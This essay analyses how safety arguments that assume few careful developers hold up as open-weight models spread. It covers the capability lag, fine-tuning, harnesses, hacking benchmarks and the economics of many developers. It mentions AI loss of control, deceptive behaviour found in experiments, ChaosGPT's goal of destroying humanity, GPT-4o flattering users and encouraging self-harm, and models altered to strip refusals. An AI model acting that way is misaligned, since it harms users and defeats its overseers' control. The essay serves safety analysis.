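# Safety arguments that assume careful AI developers, and how they hold up when almost anyone can build

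## What do arguments from careful developers assume?

Many arguments that advanced AI will be safe, and many plans for making it safe, assume that a handful of companies train the most capable systems. They also assume that these companies test each system before release, run it on their own computers, watch for misuse, and repair or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. These assumptions are reassuring because they imply that a developer will notice if its model could help a terrorist, and that somebody will be there to stop an AI agent that goes wrong.

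The picture still fits most of the leading American models, but it does not fit many of the best Chinese ones, which anyone can download and which American companies use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The journalist Hall wrote in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) that the spread of such models is exposing the limits of an approach that depends on developers keeping control of their technology. How much of the reassurance depends on that control is less obvious than it looks.

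### Models, training and agents

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and change it. This is called an **open-weight model**, and examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A **closed model** stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and the public can use it only through a service they control, as people use OpenAI's GPT-5 through ChatGPT. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but the term is imprecise because their developers seldom publish the training data or code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that openness spreads power, reduces single points of failure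 and lets outsiders do safety research.

Developers make a model in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model fresh from this stage might continue a chemistry textbook fluently but answer a plain question badly. **Post-training** then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. For example, a developer may reward the answers that human raters prefer, so that the model learns to explain chemistry to a student and to refuse someone who wants a poison.

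**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, as when a hospital trains a general model on its X-ray images. Anyone who has the model's weights can do it. In distillation, a related method, one model learns from the outputs of another. DeepSeek reportedly used R1's outputs to fine-tune its V3 model for about $10,000, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

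A model on its own only produces outputs. An **agent harness** is the software around it that supplies tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. A harness might let a model read a mailbox, write a reply, send it and go on to the next message. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the harness and not from the model alone. **Vibe coding** means making software by telling an AI what to build and accepting its code without reading it closely. For example, a café owner might ask for a booking page, click through it once and put it online without knowing where it stores customers' phone numbers.

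### Few, careful and in control

The phrase "careful developers" combines three claims: that there are few developers, that they are careful (both willing and able to make their systems safe), and that they keep control of a system after releasing it. Each claim can be false while the other two are true.

Two OpenAI releases show how a developer's control depends on whether it keeps a model closed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the copies already on other people's machines. *Open Technical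 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases to make this point. OpenAI's caution and the number of its rivals are the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference.

A developer can be careless even when it has few competitors and full control of its models. Suppose that only two companies can train advanced models, that both keep them on their own servers, and that the one in second place cuts its safety testing from three months to a week to catch up. Good intentions are not enough either. Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) remarks that nobody yet knows how to align AI, that is, to make its goals and conduct reliably match what people intend, so the large companies have not solved the problem either. But being careful still has to include having good intentions, because if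 the person an AI system serves wants to do harm, making the system more faithful to that person makes things worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem".

Arguments from careful developers also assume that developers are few, which matters even if all of them are careful and in control. Suppose each developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent. With three developers, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 0.3%. With a thousand, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The numbers are invented, and real accidents would not be independent, but the example shows that a standard of care that suffices for three developers may be far too low for a thousand.

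In practice the three assumptions tend to fail together. A developer who publishes weights gives up control of them, and everyone who then fine-tunes a copy becomes a developer of a sort, whose care nobody has checked. How far the number of developers grows depends on who counts as one. Only a few organisations can pay for pretraining at the frontier, which Alexander finds somewhat reassuring, since people who download a model today can use it "but not improve upon it" in the way a leading laboratory could. Many more people can alter a finished model. Releasing weights therefore weakens an argument that assumes few pretrainers less than one that assumes few people can fine-tune, and those who offer such arguments don't always say which they mean.

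### "Mainly a labs problem"

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, examines the assumption that AI operators are careful. Loss of control is, roughly, the danger that an AI system will act against its operators' intentions and that they will be unable to stop it. The essay points out that nearly all research on this danger assumes an operator who takes some baseline level of precaution, and studies which precautions are enough. Much less work examines what happens if the operator takes none.

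That could come about through a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, expected that a country only two months ahead of its rival would have "no margin at all for safety". The essay is a little less gloomy about races, because states and large laboratories have both the money and the motive to keep some precautions in place. On this view, the more likely and more neglected case is that of individuals and small organisations building powerful systems from open models. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early AI agent, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It did no serious damage. The episode is almost no evidence of what such agents could do, but it does show that at least one person was willing to try.

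Why were researchers not more worried? The author put the question to several of them during a week at Constellation, a research centre, in August 2024. The most common answer had two premises:

1. Closed models are more capable than open ones, so any sign of loss of control will appear first in a closed model inside a laboratory.
2. The gap between the best closed and the best open models will then give the world time to react.

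The researchers concluded from these that laboratories would stop releasing open models, or governments would make them stop, before the public got a model that could escape control. The essay calls this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" and describes it as the majority view, based on one person's conversations rather than a survey. But Alexander did defend a similar position in print in 2026, in which closed models would give about six months' warning.

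The conclusion depends on three assumptions beyond its two premises. Somebody in a laboratory has to see the danger and say so, other people have to agree, and every developer of comparable open models has to stop or be made to stop. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* raises an objection to each of these assumptions.

**Laboratories may keep quiet.** They have become more secretive and more commercial. The author thought Anthropic's disclosure commitments were probably the strongest at the time, but even Anthropic promised to publish only summaries for deployed models, and nothing about models still in development.

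**Experts have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning.** When experiments produced signs of deceptive behaviour in leading models, researchers disagreed about whether to be concerned. Buck Shlegeris, who works on this problem, doubted that experts would quickly agree on such evidence when they could not agree on what a Californian AI bill said.

**Other developers may carry on.** Mark Zuckerberg has argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can scrutinise them. A company that believes this has no reason to stop when a competitor warns of danger, and one powerful open model creates roughly the same worldwide risk as a dozen.

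**Governments have not promised to step in.** Prominent figures and companies in the industry fiercely opposed the same California bill, SB 1047, although the author considered its provisions on open models relatively modest.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The two about warnings describe habits that could change, and to some extent have. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out which tests and protections a model needs at each level of danger, although Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures remained voluntary. The objection about other developers is stronger because it holds even without secrecy or bad faith, as long as one developer sincerely believes in openness. The objection about governments matters mainly because of that one, since developers who can't be persuaded would have to be compelled.

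A commenter on the essay pointed out a difficulty its author had missed, which is that weights already in public hands can gain abilities later. When Meta released its open-weight Llama 3 405B in July 2024, nobody could have turned it into a model that reasons at length before answering. By February 2025, anyone with the hardware could do so very cheaply by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked examples. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, stopping releases on the day a laboratory first sees the danger comes too late for the models that are already out. This also makes Alexander's remark about improvement somewhat less reassuring, because a person who downloads a model may be unable to advance the frontier but can still apply what others have since discovered.

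### The reply from safety researchers

Another commenter, who develops safety techniques for AI developers, thought the essay had confused how likely operators are to be reckless with how much technical research should be about reckless operators. A technique for reducing risk helps only someone who wants to reduce it, so research on such techniques has to imagine a developer who is trying. As the commenter put it, "why else would they use the techniques I study?" This doesn't mean the researcher expects every developer to try.

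This seems right as a defence of the research. People who design seat belts have to assume that somebody will wear them, and nobody takes this as a prediction about all drivers. But making this defence means conceding the point most important to the essay's argument, that even successful research would make a system safe only if its operator adopted it.

The commenter also argued that it is better for some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, to have safe systems even if others are running dangerous ones. The safe systems can help defend against attacks, and can compete with the dangerous ones for resources and in research. This argument requires only that the strongest developers be careful and remain the strongest, which is a much weaker demand than that all developers be careful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in the comments on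 a sequel by the same essayist, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don’t Include Open Source AI*. He suggested that by the time an open model could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, the leaders would have far more capable AI systems that would probably find and stop the plot. He added twice that he was not confident of this.

### Eight arguments and what they need

People expect careful developers to handle other dangers besides loss of control. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a February 2026 essay by the same author, examines the defences that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed against a range of dangers. It finds that trained-in restraint, monitoring of users and limits on access all depend on outsiders not having the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how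 much control the developer needs over the environment in which the model runs. One can sort arguments for reassurance similarly, by which of the three assumptions each relies on.

| Argument | How it is supposed to work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will hold back | Whoever finds a dangerous ability in a model declines to release it | Few and careful: everyone able to build such a model must make the same choice |
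| The model will refuse | Post-training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests | Careful and in control: the developer must do this training, and nobody else may undo it |
| The provider will intervene | The company running the model watches for misuse, blocks users and withdraws bad versions | Careful and in control: use must pass through the company's own service |
| A human supervises | A person follows what an agent does and can stop it | Careful and in control: whoever assembles the agent must want supervision, and the approval steps must stay in the harness |
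| An engineer reviews | Someone who understands the code reads it before anyone relies on it | Few and careful: builders must be able to read code, or be few enough for skilled reviewers to keep up |
| Tests and laws catch danger | Evaluators examine a system, and regulators act on what they find | All three: regulators must be able to find the developers, developers must test honestly, and the system in use must be the one they tested |
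| The leaders' head start protects | The most advanced developers meet each danger first, then warn others and prepare | Few and careful: nobody else may reach the danger at the same time, and the leaders must use the interval well |
| Good AI outweighs bad | Well-run systems defend against badly run ones | Few and careful, in a weak sense: the most powerful systems must be in careful hands, whatever happens elsewhere |

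In the rows on supervision and code review, "careful" has to describe both the company that trained the model and the person who assembles an agent or puts a program online. That person may never have thought of themselves as an AI developer.

We can test all eight arguments the same way. We first grant the three assumptions, that developers are few, careful and in control, and ask whether the argument works. If it fails even then, it was already weak, and the spread of open models is not the cause. If it works, we remove an assumption it needs and see what is left. There may be nothing, or there may be a more modest argument that covers fewer systems or gives us less time but is still useful.

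## How many people can now build and run advanced AI?

Most of these arguments hold only if there are few developers. The number of developers differs between layers of the work, and each layer usually costs much less than the one before. The head counts in the table are rough guesses, meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Layer | What it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a leading model | Trillions of words of text, and thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months | One or two dozen organisations |
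| Post-training a large model | A pretrained model, a large cluster of chips, and engineers who can design training tasks | Perhaps a few hundred organisations |
| Fine-tuning a smaller model | Downloaded weights, some examples and a few rented chips | Hundreds of thousands of people |
| Building an agent harness | Ordinary programming, or a harness that somebody else has published | Millions of people |
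| Making software by prompting | An account with an AI service | Almost anyone who can describe what they want |

### From pretraining to prompting

Large companies still do the pretraining. Zeng, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5* that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, trained its GLM-5 model on 27 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The research institute Epoch AI maintains a table of models, and the companies that recur near the top are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Counting the companies a step behind them, the total is one or two dozen.

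GLM-5.3 suggests that these organisations are not the only ones that can make a more capable model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company used the same base model for both and greatly expanded the post-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to that later training. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which sets long tasks on a computer's command line, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. These are the company's own figures, though British and American government testers also got 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which supports the starting figure on that test. Z.ai adds that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected.

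Z.ai automated much of the work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how AI agents built the practice environments and a separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable, then scored the attempts. Z.ai used a grader's judgments only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough chips could have tried the same thing on its own copy. It might well have done worse, because the weights don't come with the know-how of Z.ai's engineers, who also more than doubled the speed of their training system, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. But the example shows that a model can gain a great deal of ability in two months without anybody paying for more pretraining, so counting only the organisations that pretrain models leaves out others that could make an existing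 model much more capable.

Many more people can fine-tune models, at least smaller ones. The download page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month but listed only three fine-tuned versions, compared with 37 versions compressed to run on less hardware. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one company's servers may download the same files many times, and most fine-tuned versions probably never appear on a public page. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that far more people want to run a model this size than are able or willing to retrain it.

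Adding a harness to a model requires no further training. Z.ai ran many of its tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic built for its own models, so a person who wants an agent can run one company's open model in another company's software. A good harness can make a model more capable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the paper's tests but was less useful in practice, partly because Anthropic had the better harness. People who make software by prompting don't even need to program, because the AI writes the code.

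### How far behind are open models?

The small number of pretrainers would matter a great deal if their models' best abilities stayed exclusive to them. Those abilities stay exclusive for the length of the **capability lag**, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because people have measured different things.

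Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into one index. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed model on this index by an average of four months. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and the gap at about 7 points.

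The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). Each score has a margin of error of several points, so K2.6 may have been level with Gemini. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

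The measured gap also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measuring on release day captures the gap at its smallest, a problem that Epoch AI's daily average avoids.

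The estimated lag between open and closed models depends most on which tests are used. One comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. In 2026, the lag was about 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions. The most likely explanation is that some developers train on the public questions, or on very similar tasks, so their models do better on those tests than on unfamiliar work.

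GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Both models scored about 91% on a public test of graduate science, but on a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

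Some of the gap on private tests may come from how the models are hosted. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. CAISI avoided that problem by running the weights on its own cloud servers, and it still found a large gap.

### The lag in hacking ability

General indexes may be poor measures of a particular danger. The best-measured danger is computer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years of security experience. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

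AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and few simulated networks. A model that gets stuck halfway through a network may lack a particular hacking skill, or may just be bad at following a long plan.

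CAISI's separate tests also placed GLM-5.2's hacking skills about four months behind the frontier. But the closed models it had caught up with came out in February 2026, before a large jump in April with the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next big open release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was still well behind the best American models when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it in July. On average it reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

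GLM-5.3 then closed part of the gap. Epoch AI also keeps an index of hacking skills, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), or 6 to 7 months behind. The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the index differs from AISI's method, so they don't establish that the lag had grown since the summer, though it had not obviously shrunk either.

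### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up with closed ones faster than before. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed model introduced a new kind of ability, and measure how long open models took to match that first model. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up on reasoning at length before answering, and between 4.8 and 6 months on working as agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

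That trend rests on three points and depends on which model one picks as the start of an era. Other evidence doesn't support it. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how easily a single index can produce a dramatic answer. He extended the trend in the shrinking gap on one index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but when he averaged 18 benchmarks, he got a nearly flat line at just under five months. When that date came, Raschka's figure for the best open model was the 93 days already mentioned.

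All these measurements count from the day a closed model becomes public, so they understate the gap. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that Anthropic may have held Mythos for about 114 days before the public got a comparable model, Fable 5. If a laboratory has a closed model ready for nearly four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the laboratory had the ability almost eight months before everyone else.

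Adding the whole delay to the public lag would overstate the gap, because open developers also take time between finishing a model and publishing it. Companies have also been delaying releases for years, so the delay can't explain why the gap might be shrinking. But the delay does make the public lag the wrong measure of how early a laboratory could see a danger coming. Half a year seems a fair single estimate of how far openly published models trail the models on sale. The gap to laboratories' private models is probably longer, and harder to measure.

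### What does it cost to run one?

Using an open model through a hosting company is cheap. AISI calculated that a long run on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens at developers' advertised rates, would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was a weaker attacker than GLM-5.2, but on the short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

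Self-hosting a large model, which means running it on machines one owns or rents, is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and processing text takes more. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters and would need six such chips. It uses only around 40 billion of them for any one token, which greatly reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may use different ones. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could manage this by renting a server, but few people could do it at home.

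People can run smaller models instead. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimated that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, needs hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. One user got about 20 tokens a second from an Nvidia machine costing around $6,000. jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run a capable hacking model day and night, including versions that others have modified to remove refusals. The price seems right, but the claim about ability is a guess, since jyn had no hacking scores for the Flash model and assumed they would be close to the full model's.

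Speed also limits what a home machine can do. At 20 tokens a second, it writes about 1.7 million tokens a day, while AISI allowed up to 100 million for a single attack. Part of that total is text the model reads, which is faster than writing. Even so, a home machine gives its owner privacy and independence but is still far too slow to run a large team of agents.

Small models are also improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. If this still holds, models that match today's frontier will run on consumer hardware within a year.

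### Distillation and chips

Distillation is one reason followers can keep up. A company that wants a better coding model can send a stronger one thousands of programming problems, keep the answers that work, and train its own model to produce answers like them. It can check many of the answers automatically by running the code, and it avoids much of the expensive trial and error the leader needed to discover how to solve such problems. DeepSeek improved V3 cheaply in this way, using R1's answers.

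A follower can distill only what the stronger model shows in its answers, and its own model has to be good enough to learn from them. It also needs access to the stronger model, and the leader can block suspicious customers or hide the model's reasoning. It is unclear how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Cloutier and colleagues don't separate it from ordinary reverse engineering, in which rivals work out what a leader did and repeat it. If distillation matters a lot, the lag makes followers look more capable than they would be without a leader to copy.

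A shortage of chips limits how many customers a developer can serve, but it may also give the developer one more reason to release its model's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. When a developer publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model from their own chips.

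Training is harder to hand over to others. Chinese companies had been getting around American export controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to these overseas chips.

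That would slow the arrival of new open models, but it would not affect the models people already have or the American companies that publish weights. On 3 December 2026 the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the closed frontier. So if Chinese releases had stopped before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals came out, the public would have been about six months behind instead of three. The rule might delay public access by a few months, and by more if American companies also stopped publishing weights. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

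### Where developers are still few

Few developers can pretrain frontier models, and that will probably still be true while each new generation needs a huge cluster of chips. Fairly few post-train the largest models, although GLM-5.3 shows how much a company can do at that stage without a new base model. But many people fine-tune models, build agents or write prompts, so any safety argument that needs their number to be small rests on a false premise.

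Even in pretraining, the computation needed to match a given frontier model falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and that it scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if the estimate is far off, Kimi K2.5 would still have used much less computation. The number of organisations that can build the world's best model may stay at a handful for years, but more will become able to build one as good as today's best. If today's best is already good enough to do serious harm, the risk depends on how many organisations can match it.

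## When does one careless developer undo the care of the rest?

How much the number of capable developers matters depends on how their care combines. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three cases. In the **total effort** case, many people build one wall, and its strength depends on their combined work, so a lazy builder weakens it slightly. In the **weakest link** case, each person builds a stretch of wall and attackers climb over the lowest, so one lazy builder can lose the city. In the **best shot** case, each person builds a complete wall and only the highest matters, so one hard worker protects everybody. The last two terms go back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983).

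*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in the magazine Resources, gives a real hazard for each case. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still be spreading. Climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions, so no country can stop it alone. An asteroid on course for Earth calls for one best shot, which a single country could pay for and carry out.

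AI has all three kinds of problem. If a model's weights could help someone build a weapon, one developer who publishes them makes them available to everyone. The harm from badly made software mostly adds up, so a thousand booking pages that leak data do roughly a thousand times the damage of one. Only one team has to discover a method for making AI systems safe, but others have to use it.

Adding developers can therefore improve or reduce safety. Varian shows that a total-effort system becomes more reliable as the group grows, because whoever finds care easiest does the work, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very easy. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the group grows, because whoever finds care hardest sets the level for everyone.

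Hirshleifer found that people shirk less when each of them can ruin the result, which is one reason for optimism about weakest links. He used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. But this holds only for people who care about the result and know it depends on them, which may not be true of somebody who puts an agent online for fun.

### The arithmetic of many developers

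Suppose that each of n developers has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given period, and that their disasters are independent. One developer gets through the period safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five developers at 1% risk each, the total risk is 4.9%. With 5,000 developers at 0.1% each, it is 99.3%, even though each is ten times safer than the original five. To bring the total back to 4.9%, each of the 5,000 would have to reduce its risk to about 0.001%. When the total is small, it roughly equals the number of developers times the risk from each, so a thousand times as many developers must each be a thousand times as safe to keep it the same.

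Nobody knows the real value of p. Disasters are also not independent when thousands of people fine-tune the same few models and inherit the same flaws. Suppose the 5,000 developers use ten base models, 500 to a model, and that all the users of a model have a disaster together or not at all. There are then only ten independent chances of disaster, and the probability of at least one disaster falls from 99.3% to 1%. The expected number of disasters is still five, but a small chance of 500 at once has replaced the near-certainty of a few.

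Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If there is a 50% chance that present models cannot cause a disaster, no matter who runs them, the chance that at least one of 5,000 developers causes a disaster with them can't be more than 50%.

The later developers may also have weaker models. If five leading developers each run a 1% risk and 5,000 later developers each run a one-in-a-million risk, the later developers raise the total risk only from 4.9% to 5.4%. But open models trail closed ones by only about half a year, so the later developers' risk won't stay that low unless the world's defences improve as fast as the models do.

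Finally, a dangerous ability may do limited harm if using it takes a lot of work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same group could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. So n should count only the people who have everything the harm requires. A computer attack may require little more than a model and a rented server, but a biological weapon still requires a laboratory.

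### When everybody means well

A developer can also do harm through an honest mistake, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make it. Suppose five laboratories, all of which care only about the common good, are each deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The true value of publishing is −1 on some scale, and they estimate it at −2.2, −1.7, −1.0, −0.4 and +0.3. The average estimate is correct and four of the laboratories hold back, but the fifth publishes because its own estimate is positive.

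Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the **unilateralist's curse** in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of mistaking a project worth −1 for a good one. By the formula above, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or optimistic on average, because the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead.

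Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is to require a higher estimate before acting. Someone who alone favours a project should ask how good it is likely to be, given that everyone else thinks it is bad. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, the best rule for two people is to act only on estimates above 0.54, and for four people only on estimates above 1. The laboratory with the estimate of +0.3 would then have held back. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found that even an arbitrary rule, under which only the tallest person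 may decide, does nearly as well, because height has nothing to do with optimism. They recommend a more practical version, deferring to laws and institutions that already prevent people from acting alone.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that rational people can allow for the unilateralist's curse, which is often treated as an inherent flaw in collective action. They can, but only if they know roughly how many others face the same choice. A company with four rivals knows this, but a person uploading a modified model usually doesn't.

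Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their advice to conform. That is a good reason not to make conformity a general habit, but a weaker reason to publish dangerous weights, because nobody can take them back and the curse does the most damage when an action is irreversible.

Requiring everyone to agree is also risky, because one mistaken person can block a good project. If a safety agreement needs every developer's signature, the developer who most underestimates its value decides whether it goes ahead.

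### Why more rivals can mean less caution

So far each developer's level of care has been fixed, but competition can lower it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The smaller µ is, the more the result depends on the teams' safety levels rather than their capabilities.

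The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team considers reducing its safety by a small amount ε.

- **The gain.** The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
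- **The cost.** The team's AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The expected cost is ε/n.

These balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but it gains just as much as before by taking fewer precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, three teams run a 33% risk of disaster and five run a 60% risk.

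The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. When µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

This model covers rivals who could win, and it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. It may describe the one or two dozen organisations that pretrain leading models, but not the many people who fine-tune them. There is some sign of the same pressure in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

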